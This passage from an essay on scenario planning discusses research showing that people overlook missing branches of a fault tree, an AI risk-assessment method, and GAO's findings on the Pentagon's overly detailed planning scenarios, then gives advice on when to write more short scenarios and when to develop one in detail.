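Computers can write far more than 15 scenarios, but the difficulty remains. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* judges methods of generating very large numbers of scenarios by four standards, rather than by how many scenarios they produce. The standards are whether a method can work without a good initial model, how many dimensions it considers, how thoroughly it explores them, and how much people learn from the results.

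### People rarely notice what is missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice a gap in a list and allow for it, using the example of a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem. The researchers gave people different versions of the tree and asked how likely each branch was to be the cause.

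When a fault tree is missing a branch, people should give more weight to "all other problems". If people shown the full tree assign 20% to ignition faults and 10% to other problems, people shown a tree without the ignition branch should assign 30% to other problems. But the participants in *Fault Trees* were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people move only part of a missing branch's probability to "all other": they can't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

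Any of these could affect readers of a scenario set, especially an official one. The survey in which AI researchers gave "other" scenarios a median of 20% should also be read with caution. The researchers clearly remembered that the list was incomplete, but if they made the same mistake as the people thinking about cars, 20% was too low.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, as support theory would later predict. Four chemical attacks in a list of 15 may therefore worry readers more than a single entry for "chemical attack", even if nobody intends them to count the entries. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Planners who want to fill a gap would do better to name the missing danger, because more detail on the existing branches is unlikely to remind anyone of it.

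A list of prompts can help assessors find the missing branches. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, complain that AI developers often test for a few commonly cited dangers and don't record why they chose them. In their method, assessors start from a classification of an AI system's knowledge, capabilities and access, and look for possible harms under each heading. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is little or no past data on new or very rare events. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that ordinary fault trees may not be enough for AI, because an AI system can fail in ways that no engineer has included. Their classification can't list all of these either, so they recommend leaving an ample margin for unforeseen dangers.

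### What detail cost the Pentagon

In 2002 the American defence department set up a system called Support for Strategic Analysis to give everyone the same starting point for planning. The army, navy, air force and marines had each used assumptions that favoured their own forces, so the defence secretary could not fairly compare, say, more ships with more fighter aircraft. For each threat, the system was supposed to produce three documents of increasing detail: a general scenario, a plan for fighting the war, and a "Detailed View" of the numbers and types of units needed.

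GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that the system had not given leaders what they needed. Officials said it took one to two years to build and approve the Detailed View for a single threat. The 2018 defence strategy named five main threats: China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorism. Completing them one after another at that speed would take five to ten years, while the law requires a new strategy at least every four years. The office responsible stopped building Detailed Views in 2012. The armed services still wanted the detail for their computer models, so some of it moved into the war plans, which then became slow to produce as well. By September 2018, no Detailed View was available.

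The detail also made the scenarios hard to vary. Officials told GAO that the services generally hadn't tested how their results would change under different assumptions. Even a very detailed scenario can mislead readers if its assumptions aren't tested. All four services, for example, tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for war, even though GAO had reported that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more.

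Besides the amount of detail, the services' own interests contributed to the problem. They feared that unconventional analysis might lead to cuts in their forces or funding, and they used their part in writing the scenarios to include the equipment they favoured. Simpler scenarios would not have removed that incentive. The department disputed some of the criticism, saying that the system had been poorly implemented but was not fundamentally unsound, and that the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use. GAO accepted that the services did some of this testing but maintained that important assumptions remained untested.

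One air force study shows how useful a small variation can be. Analysts compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters and different levels of spending on munitions and base defence. They found that the air force could reduce its risk by keeping F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions. To find this out, they needed both a fairly detailed scenario and variations on it.

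The department later adopted a compromise in a February 2022 memorandum. Analysts must include at least one case based on the common starting point, and leaders expect further cases that depart from it. Analysts must also test how the result would change if new technology worked better or worse than planned. GAO now counts all three of its recommendations as implemented, although the memorandum does not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date.

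### When to widen and when to deepen

Planners should usually write a wider range of short scenarios before developing one in detail, because they can't tell which one deserves a year's work until they have seen the alternatives. Short scenarios also partly address the British objection that several pandemic scenarios would take too much work, since a one-page scenario takes far less effort than a full plan.

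Writers can decide when to stop by counting what each new scenario adds to the list of things an organisation needs to be able to do. Suppose a ministry's first four scenarios reveal 20 things it can't yet do, the next four reveal six more, and the four after that reveal only one. Another short scenario is then probably worth less than a closer look at one of the twelve. This test works only if the writers are trying to make each scenario different. Four more chemical attacks would have added little to the American list, but the list could still have been incomplete. Outsiders can suggest scenarios that differ from the writers' own, as the Centre's reviewers did when they proposed a different end to the arms race.

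A scenario is worth developing in detail when a decision depends on quantities, timing or the order of events. A short scenario can show that hospitals might run out of masks, but a ministry needs a detailed one to learn whether they would run out in two weeks or ten, and whether a factory could start production before then. The ministry should include a detail if changing it could change the plan, and leave out the rest, much as the bioenergy analysts dropped a fourth condition that contributed little. It should also rerun the scenario with the most doubtful assumptions changed, so the scenario must be simple enough to run more than once.

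Planners also need to widen the set of scenarios again when events rule some out, as they have with The Plateau, or when a detailed scenario exposes a failure that none of the short ones contained. When preparation is cheap and the possible damage is enormous, they should accept many false alarms in return for wider coverage. When a measure is expensive or harmful in itself, they need a more precise description of the futures that would justify it.
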